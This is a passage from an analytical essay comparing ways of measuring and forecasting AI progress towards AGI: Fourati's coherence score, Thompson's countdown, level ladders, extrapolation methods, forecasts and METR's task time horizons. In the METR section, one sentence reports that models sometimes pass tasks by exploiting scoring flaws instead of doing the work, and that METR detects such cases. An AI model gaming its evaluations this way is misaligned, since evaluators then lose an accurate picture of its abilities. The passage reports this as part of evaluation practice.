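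Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way of combining them. He replaces the ordinary average with a generalised mean. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 100, it is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

The exponent p controls how far a strong domain can make up for a weak one. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of all n scores. With p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

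Suppose one model scores 50% in all ten domains and another scores 100% in five and 0% in the other five. Both have an arithmetic mean of 50%. The first model's geometric mean is also 50%, but the second's is 0%, because a single zero makes the product zero. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one exponent.

| Profile | p = 1 (arithmetic) | p = 0.5 | p = 0 (geometric) | p = −1 (harmonic) | Average over p |
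|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten domains at 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Five at 100%, five at 0% | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 | about 12 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati starts from a score of 58% for GPT-5, the total its graders first published, though the current version of their paper gives 57%. On his preferred measure, GPT-5 is less than a quarter of the way to AGI.

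GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0%, rather than the 16% in the geometric column, because it scored zero for memory storage. To keep one zero from making the whole score zero, Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. His result corresponds to a floor of one millionth of full marks, while a floor of 1% would give 39%. The memory tests can't distinguish a model with 1% of human ability from one with a millionth of it, so they give no reason to prefer 16% to 39%.

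Fourati also considers a hypothetical GPT-6 that matches GPT-5 except for a memory score of 30%. The change raises the arithmetic mean from 58% to 61%, but it raises the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. If memory really is the bottleneck, the larger increase might better reflect how much the model's abilities had changed. But a tracker based on the geometric mean would barely move for years while other abilities improved, and then rise suddenly.

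As evidence for his measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because a puzzle score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and the similarity may be a coincidence.

In his second and more informative application, Fourati took 17 ordinary benchmarks, none of which tests memory across sessions, and calculated the same average over p for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025. The result was 67%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 72%. The stricter formula lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by five points, but it lowered GPT-5's score on the ten domains by 34 points, mainly because GPT-5 scored zero in one of them. The choice of tests therefore matters at least as much as the choice of formula. Fourati says that a percentage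 can't reflect progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

But he doesn't settle which abilities are essential. A profoundly deaf adult with full marks in the other nine domains would have an arithmetic mean of 90% and a geometric mean of 0%, or about 25% with Fourati's floor, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. His appendix takes the same approach within each domain. GPT-5's auditory score then falls from 60% to almost nothing because the model failed on telling speech sounds apart, musical judgement and rhythm, although many well-educated people can't keep a beat either.

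The objection to plain addition is strongest for long-term memory, because so much else depends on it. Todd's example of a job that current AI can't manage is organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Someone who forgot every conversation overnight would struggle with that too, even if they were very good at mathematics. A better score would penalise gaps like this heavily and a poor sense of rhythm lightly, but it would need evidence about which gaps stop a system from doing useful work.

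### Thompson's reply

Thompson published his objections on 16 October 2025, in a response he added to *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*. He first objects that the paper has the wrong target, saying that AGI has always meant the level of an average person and that expert performance belongs to superintelligence. The paper partly supports this, since it says 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, not just someone with a degree. For instance, full marks in mathematics require competition-level geometry.

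Yet GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics. It lost its 43 points elsewhere: ten for storing memories, seven for speed, six each for working memory, retrieval and vision, four for hearing, three for reasoning and one for culture. Average adults do many of these things without effort, such as remembering the plot of a film they saw at the weekend or answering promptly when someone says hello. Some of the memory tasks are harder. One requires recalling at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words after two days, with almost no wrong words added, and few people of any education could do that without practice. Lowering the bar to the average adult would probably add a few points to GPT-5's score, but it wouldn't remove the main gaps.

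Thompson also attacks Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which he calls highly controversial. He quotes a 2019 critique arguing that the combination of theories behind it should be undone, and he cites McGrew's own view that general intelligence is a statistical artefact. The paper calls the theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but it also refers readers to two critiques from 2019. McGrew's view does little to undermine the AGI score, which uses the broad abilities as a list of things to test and doesn't require a single general intelligence behind them. Thompson relies on intelligence testing too, since his own table includes an average IQ.

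A more serious problem is that factor analysis describes how people differ from one another. Nearly all healthy adults remember something from one conversation to the next, so a theory built on differences between people may tell us little about how much that ability matters to a mind that lacks it. Weighting the abilities equally leaves that question unanswered.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Thompson about whether the definition of AGI should include physical abilities. They deliberately leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors. They use the separate term "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Thompson doesn't consider an intelligence general if it can't act in the physical world. Both positions are consistent, and more test results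 won't settle the disagreement.

His last complaint is that the choice of authors, especially a long-time AI critic from New York University, biased the paper against current systems. This describes Marcus, though Thompson doesn't name him. The complaint doesn't count against the results, which anyone can challenge by testing GPT-5 on a task and reporting a different outcome.

### Why one tracker showed 88% and the other 57%

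Thompson considers o3 comparable to GPT-5, so the two trackers can be compared on roughly like models.

| | GPT-4 | o3 (Thompson) or GPT-5 (AGI score) | Points gained | Share of the remaining distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's countdown | 48% | 88% | 40 | 77% |
| AGI score | 27% | 57% | 30 | 41% |

The two trackers differ most in the distance remaining to AGI. Thompson's tracker had 52 points left after GPT-4 and 12 by o3. On the AGI score, the remaining distance shrank only from 73 points to 43.

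The difference in endpoint explains less than one might expect. Thompson's average human is an easier standard than a well-educated adult, which should raise his percentages. But he also requires a body, which neither o3 nor GPT-5 has, and that should lower them. He could hardly have reached 88% in December 2024 if physical abilities made up much of his scale, because by his own table no robot had yet passed the coffee test or assembled furniture.

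The weights explain more, because a weighted average can produce very different totals from the same results. GPT-5 would score 100% if all the weight went to mathematics and 0% if it all went to memory storage. If the AGI score counted only general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-4 would have 18 points out of 40, or 45%, and GPT-5 would have 36, or 90%. Both percentages are within three points of Thompson's figures.

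Two matches could be luck, and these four domains are easy to pick in hindsight. But those domains are largely what written exams test, and Thompson's larger steps up to the end of 2024 rested mostly on language models and exam results. His table of abilities includes remembering about seven items at once but not remembering anything the next day, which is where GPT-5 lost the most points.

The trackers also calculate their scores differently. Hendrycks and his co-authors grade one model at a time, so a new model could score lower than an old one. Thompson keeps a running total for the whole field, and any system can add to it. In July 2023, for example, he added two points for RT-2, a robot model from Google DeepMind, and those points are still part of the 88% he recorded for o3. His number describes the state of AI on a given date, not the abilities of the model listed beside it.

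This makes "like models" a loose description of the comparison. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released GPT-5 the following August, when Thompson's countdown was at 94%. When he wrote his reply in October 2025, it was at 95%, 38 points above the current AGI score for GPT-5. Neither tracker is simply wrong about the models, because the two weight abilities differently. Thompson had given most of his points to abilities that language models already had, while more than a third of the AGI score depended on memory, retrieval and speed, where they had barely improved.

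### Levels instead of percentages

Some scales rank AI systems by level without measuring the distance between levels. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), which rates systems on how many tasks they can do and, separately, how well they do them. Todd describes IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as strong but narrow, and GPT-2, an early language model, as perhaps general but weak. A general system counts as competent AGI when it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled people, and as expert AGI at the 90th. The next levels are "virtuoso", at the 99th percentile, and superhuman, which no person can match.

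According to Todd, the 2025 update of DeepMind's paper still placed current systems at "emerging" AGI, the rung below competent. The paper had put the leading chatbots on the same rung in 2023. Over roughly the same period the AGI score rose from 27% to 57%, so the ladder didn't reflect a large improvement. Its advantage is that it doesn't imply AI is a certain fraction of the way up.

Like the AGI score, DeepMind's later framework, from March 2026, has ten parts, but a system must match the median adult on all of them. A system that is superhuman at nine and poor at the tenth doesn't qualify. In Fourati's terms, this corresponds to the lowest possible exponent, where only the weakest score counts. The rule makes it clear whether a system is AGI, but is little help in measuring how close a system is if it falls short.

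OpenAI's ladder is based on kinds of work instead of percentiles. Its five levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents that can act for a user, innovators that help invent things, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. According to Thompson's log, OpenAI presented the scheme to its staff on 9 July 2024 and said it was about to reach the second level. It described reasoners as systems that solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate working without tools. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, two months later.

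AI hasn't mastered one kind of work before moving on to the next, as the order of these levels implies it would. In December 2023, nine months before the first reasoning model appeared, DeepMind researchers used a language model to find new results in mathematics, which looks more like the work of an innovator than of a chatbot. In 2026 AI was much further ahead in mathematics but, by Todd's account, still couldn't manage the bathroom contractor, which is a job for an agent. The same generation of AI therefore belongs at level four if judged by its mathematics, but below level three if judged by how it handles a bathroom renovation.

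### A clock for danger

The AI Safety Clock, from the Swiss business school IMD, is modeled on the Doomsday Clock that atomic scientists have kept since 1947. Midnight stands for AGI beyond human control. IMD sets the time by considering how sophisticated and autonomous AI has become, how far it can act through physical systems, and how it is regulated. IMD started the clock at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and had moved it to 20 minutes a year later.

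IMD's clock measures danger, so better regulation could in principle move the hand backwards even while AI became more capable. Neither Thompson's countdown nor the AGI score allows for that. The AGI score has a list of what a model must do to gain another point, but IMD has no such list for its minutes, so the hand's position shows only how worried the people who set it are.

### One model, two scores in a day

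Even a tracker with a clear endpoint, sensible weights and a good formula needs test results, and those depend on how the testers run the model. For example, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. The higher score came from an adapter that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in its context. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* lists a third score, 98.6%, which OpenAI reported.

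ARC Prize uses the 62.7% figure to compare models, which makes sense because all of them are then tested under the same conditions. Someone who wants to know what Astra can do for a customer has reason to prefer the higher score, since customers can also use software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. A person taking the test would not have to forget their reasoning after every move. But if each company can design its own set-up, a higher score could reflect better engineering around the model rather than a better model.

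The AGI score has the same problem. Its memory tests forbid external tools, so a model that kept written notes and looked them up two days later would fail, even if it answered every question correctly. Hendrycks and his co-authors set this rule because they don't think looking up stored documents can replace learning from experience. A grader who allowed notes might give GPT-5 some or all of the ten points it lost on these tests, for a total of up to 67%. By contrast, Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 would hardly affect the AGI score. The checklist links that benchmark to adaptation, the ability to notice that a rule has changed and find the new one, and adaptation is worth one point out of a hundred.

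## Turning a percentage into a date

Getting a date from a countdown means extending a line through its past values until it reaches 100%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described this procedure in an October 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. Patel asked him what to put on the vertical axis. Karpathy was tempted to reject the question. He sees AI as an extension of computing, and he asked what anyone would put on the vertical axis to chart computing since the 1970s.

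People who draw the line anyway have to assume how fast AI will cover the remaining distance. Suppose it has covered 5% of the way in twenty years. At the same average speed, it needs another 380 years, but if the total distance covered doubles every year from now on, it needs a little over four.

### Centuries at a constant speed

The economist Robin Hanson (2012) assumed a constant speed in *AI Progress Estimate*. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he went back to a conference on the use of probability in AI. He guessed that in twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance it had to go to reach human-level abilities, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He concluded that AI probably had at least a century to go at current rates of progress, and maybe a great many centuries.

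Over the next five years he asked experts in other subfields the same question and added their answers to his post. He asked about each subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick an area that happened to do well. If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20/f years at the same speed, which leaves 20/f − 20 years to go.

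| Expert | Subfield | Year | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Past human level before the period began | None |

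AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* combines about fifteen such answers into a median of 372 years from 2020, which puts human-level AI in the year 2392. The figure is less exact than it looks. An expert who said 5% in 2012 implied a total of 400 years, and subtracting the twenty years already covered and the eight between 2012 and 2020 leaves 372.

To get from subfields to AI as a whole, AI Impacts had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. It might come sooner if people are willing to call a system AGI when only a few subfields have reached that level, or later if AGI depends on a subfield that doesn't exist yet.

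The same method gave a very different answer when AI Impacts applied it to its own 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. The median estimate was 36 years from 2020. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 years, those from researchers with at least ten implied 86, and those from researchers with at least twenty implied 142, although only eight people were in that last group. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, or that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen.

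A made-up example shows how recent progress could produce this pattern. Suppose an ability doubles every five years and now stands at 10 on a scale where human level is 100. Twenty years ago it stood at about 0.6, so a veteran would say the field had covered 9% of the distance. That is within Hanson's range, and at that average pace the rest would take about 190 years. Someone who joined five years ago, when the ability stood at 5, would also have seen the field cover about 5% of the distance then remaining, but in only five years. At that pace, the rest would take 90 years. If the ability keeps doubling every five years, it will reach human level in about 17 years.

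The veteran in this example should have noticed the acceleration, since more than half of the twenty-year gain came in the last five years. Hanson's early respondents noticed none, which is the best evidence for his straight line. But of the nine later respondents who commented on the pace, four reported acceleration, three a steady pace and two a slowdown. In the 2016 survey, 67% reported acceleration.

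Language processing has since advanced much faster than a straight-line extrapolation implied. Cardie's answer implied that it would reach human level in 2093. Henry Kautz told Hanson in 2016 that the field had come 10% of the way, which implied 2196, although he had also seen progress speed up in the previous five years. In 2025, Hendrycks and his co-authors gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing. Their tests don't cover everything language researchers study, but the results make it look very unlikely that reaching human level will take until 2093.

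AI Impacts also found that the 36-year extrapolation matched the researchers' answers when they were asked directly for a date. Their median answer in 2016 was 40 years, which also points to 2056. The match is weak support for the method, because other ways of asking about the date produced less consistent answers.

### Seven doublings from the end

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argues for a "historical exponential" view of technology over the "intuitive linear" view. He thinks people assume progress is linear because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, and because they remember recent years best. He describes a Nobel laureate who told a panel that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take about that long at the current rate of progress, but he believed the rate doubled every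 decade and so expected it to take only 25 years. With a steady doubling every decade, it would take about 30 years, but Kurzweil also expected the doubling to speed up.

His evidence came largely from hardware. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years at first, then every two, and by 2001 every year. Anyone applying this trend to a countdown must also assume that each doubling of computing power brings a fixed multiple of progress towards AGI, which his chart cannot show.

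One of Kurzweil's favourite illustrations, quoted in Fortune, is the Human Genome Project, which was meant to take fifteen years. After seven years, he says, only 1% was done and critics called the goal impossible. But a quantity that starts at 1% and doubles every year goes through 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64%, and passes 100% at the seventh doubling. A straight line through the first seven years would have put completion almost 700 years away.

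The official record doesn't fit Kurzweil's account exactly. NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) reports that public databases held 180 million bases of human DNA that September, or 6% of about 3 billion. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* reports that Bob Waterston, who directed one of the main sequencing centres, later put the 1998 figure at a "disappointing" 10%. Annual doubling from Kurzweil's 1% would have given about 2% by then. His main point still holds, because four doublings from 6% bring the total close to 100%, and the project's leaders planned to finish by the end of 2003.

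They had good reasons to expect faster progress. NHGRI explains that production sequencing of human DNA had begun only recently, once better technology and lower costs made it feasible. The first five-year plan had dealt mainly with mapping, data management and ethical questions, so progress in those early years was a poor guide to how fast the sequencing would go. By Waterston's account, the later growth required the centres to expand their efforts greatly, starting with new equipment.

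The leaders of the genome project also knew how many bases they had to read and had a method for reading them. Nobody has a comparable total for AGI. A countdown at 1% is seven doublings from 100% only if its publisher has measured the 1% correctly and the same methods will work for the other 99%.

Even with a known total, the percentage depended on what people meant by "done". The 1998 plan aimed to cover at least 90% of the genome in 2001, counting a rough working draft, but only a third was to meet the stricter standard of no missing or wrong letters.

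### Four dates for Thompson's 100%

Thompson's readers have tried to work out when his countdown would finish. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* lists four of these extrapolations, all from 2023, and every predicted date has now passed.

| Made in | Made by | Method | Predicted date for 100% | Countdown by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Dennis Xiloj | GPT-4, given the milestones and percentages | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
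| July 2023 | BeginningInfluence55 | Polynomial regression | October 2026 | 99% |
| October 2023 | SecretMan | Chart | July 2026 | 98% |
| December 2023 | Dennis Xiloj | GPT-4, with the updated series | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

Xiloj's second attempt used six more months of data but missed by more than his first. Thompson had raised the number from 56% to 64% in December 2023 alone, and the new fit treated that increase as part of the trend. The polynomial came within a percentage point of the right answer, but nobody knows whether the missing point will take a month or ten years. Since Thompson sets the percentages himself, even a perfect fit would predict his future judgements, which may not match the arrival of AGI.

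The choice of starting point can matter as much as the choice of curve. The next table shows when Thompson would have reached 100%, based on his June 2023 reading of 50% and each of three earlier readings.

| Earlier reading | 100% at constant speed | 100% on an exponential |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 (30%) | Late 2029 | December 2026 |
| May 2022 (39%) | May 2028 | June 2026 |
| December 2022 (39%) | September 2025 | November 2024 |

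Thompson left the number at 39% from May to December 2022. A forecaster who starts in December leaves out those seven flat months, which makes the constant-speed date more than two and a half years earlier. Both starting points are easy to defend, because May 2022 was the last time the number changed before 2023, and December 2022 begins the wave of language models that followed ChatGPT.

### Slowing down and speeding up at once

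The same log, now with more than three years of further data, still doesn't show whether progress towards Thompson's endpoint is getting faster. In percentage points, the countdown slowed sharply, rising by 40 in the 21 months from March 2023 to December 2024 but by only 11 in the next 21 months.

Measuring progress in log-odds reverses the result. The odds of a fraction p are p/(1 − p), which here is the distance covered divided by the distance left. At 88%, the odds are 88/12, or about 7.3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they stretch the scale near 0% and 100%.

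| Date | Countdown | Points gained | Odds | Log-odds | Log-odds gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 48% | | 0.92 | −0.08 | |
| December 2024 | 88% | 40 | 7.3 | 1.99 | 2.07 |
| September 2026 | 99% | 11 | 99 | 4.60 | 2.60 |

In log-odds, the gain was larger in the second period than in the first, so progress sped up. This is because the remaining gap shrank by a larger factor. It fell from 52 points to 12 in the first period, a little under a quarter of its starting size, and from 12 points to 1 in the second, a twelfth. Whether the countdown slowed down therefore depends on whether one counts the points gained or the share of the gap closed.

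The log-odds accelerated only because Thompson raised the number from 98% to 99% in September 2026. He raised it for Helix 2.5, a model that humanoid robots from the company Figure used to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes that were new to them. If he had left it at 98%, the log-odds would have risen by 1.90 in the second period, less than in the first, and the countdown would have slowed on both scales.

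From March 2023 to December 2024, the countdown's percentage grew by a factor of 1.83. At the same exponential rate, it would have passed 100% in spring 2025 and reached 161% by September 2026. Even at a constant 40 points every 21 months, it would have passed 100% by the end of June 2025.

The two scales also produce different forecasts. At 11 points every 21 months, the last point takes about two months, which would have brought the countdown to 100% in November 2026. On the log-odds scale, 100% is infinitely far away, so the countdown can never reach it at a steady pace. Getting a date from that scale requires choosing a threshold below 100%. At the pace of the last 21 months, the countdown would reach 99.9% in spring 2028.

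### Why the last percentages can take longest

Karpathy thinks people underestimate the end of such projects because they expect it to go like the beginning. In his interview with Patel, he described self-driving as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. He thinks each nine takes the same amount of work. Going from 90% to 99% adds 9 percentage points, but going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9, so a team working at a constant pace appears to slow down tenfold. In log-odds, the two steps are almost equal, at 2.4 and 2.3.

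He draws on his own experience with self-driving cars. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014 he rode in an early Waymo car that drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He then spent five years working on it at Tesla, and guesses that his team gained two or three nines in that time. In 2025 he still considered self-driving far from finished, because there were few driverless cars, they were uneconomical and people were helping them remotely.

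The march of nines applies to the abilities Thompson is waiting for, but not directly to his countdown, because his 99% isn't a machine's success rate. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* includes a humanoid control system from Apple that completed 91% of single tasks, such as opening a door or sitting down, in six homes it had not seen before. When Apple chained three tasks together, the success rate fell to 70%, compared with the 75% expected from independent steps at 91%. In separate tests on two robot arms, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20 but succeeded only 10% of the time at fitting parts together to within a millimetre, which furniture assembly requires.

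How many nines a robot needs depends on how much harm its mistakes do. Karpathy's argument is about work in which mistakes can do serious harm, such as driving or writing software that guards personal data. Patel put a human driver's error rate at one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about every seven years. A robot that occasionally spills coffee or puts a shelf in upside down does less harm, and the people whose reliability Thompson takes as his standard make such mistakes too. For his endpoint, one or two nines might be enough.

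His last percentage point may still contain more work than its size suggests. Karpathy guesses that only 10 to 20% of the economy is knowledge work that someone could do from home. Much of the rest is physical, so weighting abilities by the value of the work that uses them would leave far more than one point for robots. Patel speculated that a person who does the last 1% of an otherwise automated job becomes very valuable, because the rest of the job has to wait for them.

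Patel countered the march of nines by arguing that self-driving took so long largely because engineers had to build reliable perception and some common sense from nothing. Today's models already have both. Using them for a new kind of work might be more like taking a finished self-driving car to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. If so, many of the remaining abilities could arrive together. Karpathy agreed that current models generalise better, but said they still make many mistakes and have many gaps.

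Robotics offers some support for Patel. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published results for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the successor to its July model. Success rates rose from 5% to 100% for packing pastries with tongs, from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 0% to 70% for untying ribbon bows and from 0% to 40% for folding trousers. The same month, Robbyant, part of China's Ant Group, reported that adding one small touch model to four existing robot models raised their success rates by 14 to 25 points across 26 tasks. These are the developers' own results, but improvements on so many tasks at once are hard to explain if each task needs a long period of separate work. None of the tasks involved assembling something from many parts with fasteners, and Thompson left the countdown at 99%.

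People who build robots have changed their forecasts quickly too. In August 2026 Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, expected a breakthrough in two to three years at the fastest and five or ten at the slowest. By October, after trying GPT-6 on his company's robots, he thought it could come in one to two years. He would count it as a breakthrough if robots completed 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings on voice commands alone, which is a lower success rate than one nine (90%).

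### Starting from a date instead

A forecaster can skip the percentage and estimate the date directly. Metaculus collects such estimates and publishes the median. One of its questions asks when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI. Metaculus's *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* requires a single system with all the listed abilities. The developers can demonstrate the system or credibly state that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

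The table compares three copies of the forecast with Thompson's countdown. The middle half is the range between the dates by which the forecasters see a 25% and a 75% chance of such a system.

| Copy of the forecast | Median date | Middle half of the forecast | Thompson's countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 | 88–90% |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | 97% |
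| After June 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | At least 97% |

The February 2025 figures are from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. By June 2026, its median date had moved eight months later, even though Thompson's countdown had risen by at least seven points. Over those 16 months, the expected wait fell by only a quarter, from 32 months to 24, while the distance left on Thompson's countdown fell by at least 70%. In the newest copy of the Metaculus page, the median is more than nine months earlier than in June 2026, slightly before the February 2025 median.

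Forecasters can move a date back when progress disappoints them, but Thompson has never moved his number back. Forecasters can also be badly wrong as a group. The Decoder reported an earlier Metaculus forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years sooner than the site's forecasters had expected in early 2020. That month passed with the question still open. The newest copy gives November 2030 for a more demanding question, about the first general AI system, which is three years later than its date for the weak version.

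In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind Lifland and colleagues' forecasts, published *AI 2027*, a dated scenario in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. The group has since graded real progress as a share of the scenario's pace. If the scenario places an event m months after its start and real progress runs at a share s of the scenario's pace, the event should happen m/s months after that start. An event set 24 months in, or April 2027, would move to October 2027 at 80% of the pace, May 2028 at 65% and April 2029 at 50%.

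This method doesn't require anyone to decide what percentage of AGI exists today, but it takes the shape of future progress from the scenario. Dividing by a single share assumes that real progress will accelerate as it does in the scenario, but over a longer period. If AI speeds up its own development less than it does in the scenario, a grade based on the early months will give dates that are too early for later events, including the ones people most want to predict.

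## The case for exponential growth: the length of tasks AI can complete

Rescaling a scenario's dates assumes that the shape of the curve is correct. The best evidence that the shape is exponential comes from METR, which measures AI progress in hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no upper limit, so it can keep doubling as long as METR has tasks long enough to measure it.

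A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long those tasks take humans. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. For long tasks, METR has in mind work like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

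### Timing the people first

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three families. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) has 66 single steps from a programmer's work, each taking a person 1 to 30 seconds. HCAST has 97 software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven difficult machine learning research problems, all rated at eight hours.

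| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies to run on graphics chips, aiming for 30 times the speed |

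Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, then attempted most of the tasks while being timed. Their more than 800 attempts totaled 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 of the HCAST tasks.

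Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Models sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find these cases, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

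METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The log-odds of success equal β(log h − log t), which is a straight line when plotted against log t.

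Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

| Human time | Natural log of minutes | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.71 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 1 hour | 4.09 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 hours | 5.48 | 20% | −1.39 |

Each fourfold increase in length adds 1.39 to the logarithm and subtracts 1.39 from the log-odds, so β is 1. The log-odds reach zero at one hour, which is the horizon. On the same line, the model's predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks is about 11%. Real results scatter around the line, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that groups of similar tasks don't dominate the result.

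The last step is a second regression, of log h on each model's release date. If the points fall along a straight line, h is growing exponentially, and the line's slope r gives the doubling time, ln 2/r. For example, a slope of 0.00335 per day corresponds to a doubling time of 207 days.

### Six years on one line

Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time of the task horizon for 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The oldest model, GPT-2, had a horizon of two seconds, and the newest, o3, had one of 110 minutes. That is about a 3,300-fold increase, or between eleven and twelve doublings.

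METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, a superexponential curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, and reports that the exponential fitted much better than either. A straight line through GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and the 60 minutes of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 reaches zero around the end of January 2023, so it gives every earlier model, including GPT-2, an impossible negative horizon.

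METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that with only the early part of a curve, small changes in the data would change the estimated ceiling greatly. This is a good reason not to fit an S-curve to these data, but it doesn't rule out a later ceiling.

The comparison covers models up to March 2025, and there were already signs that a single exponential might not fit. The horizon of o3 was above the trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and Kwa and colleagues thought growth might have sped up in 2024.

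### A steeper line since 2024

In January, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, which increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the length of tasks that 14 models can complete.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
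| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The doubling time depends on where the regression starts.

| Models released from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
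|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new figure for the whole period reuses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. On both sets of tasks, measuring from a later date gives a shorter doubling time, which suggests that progress sped up. But changing the tasks also made the line steeper, even though the models were the same. The new set lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

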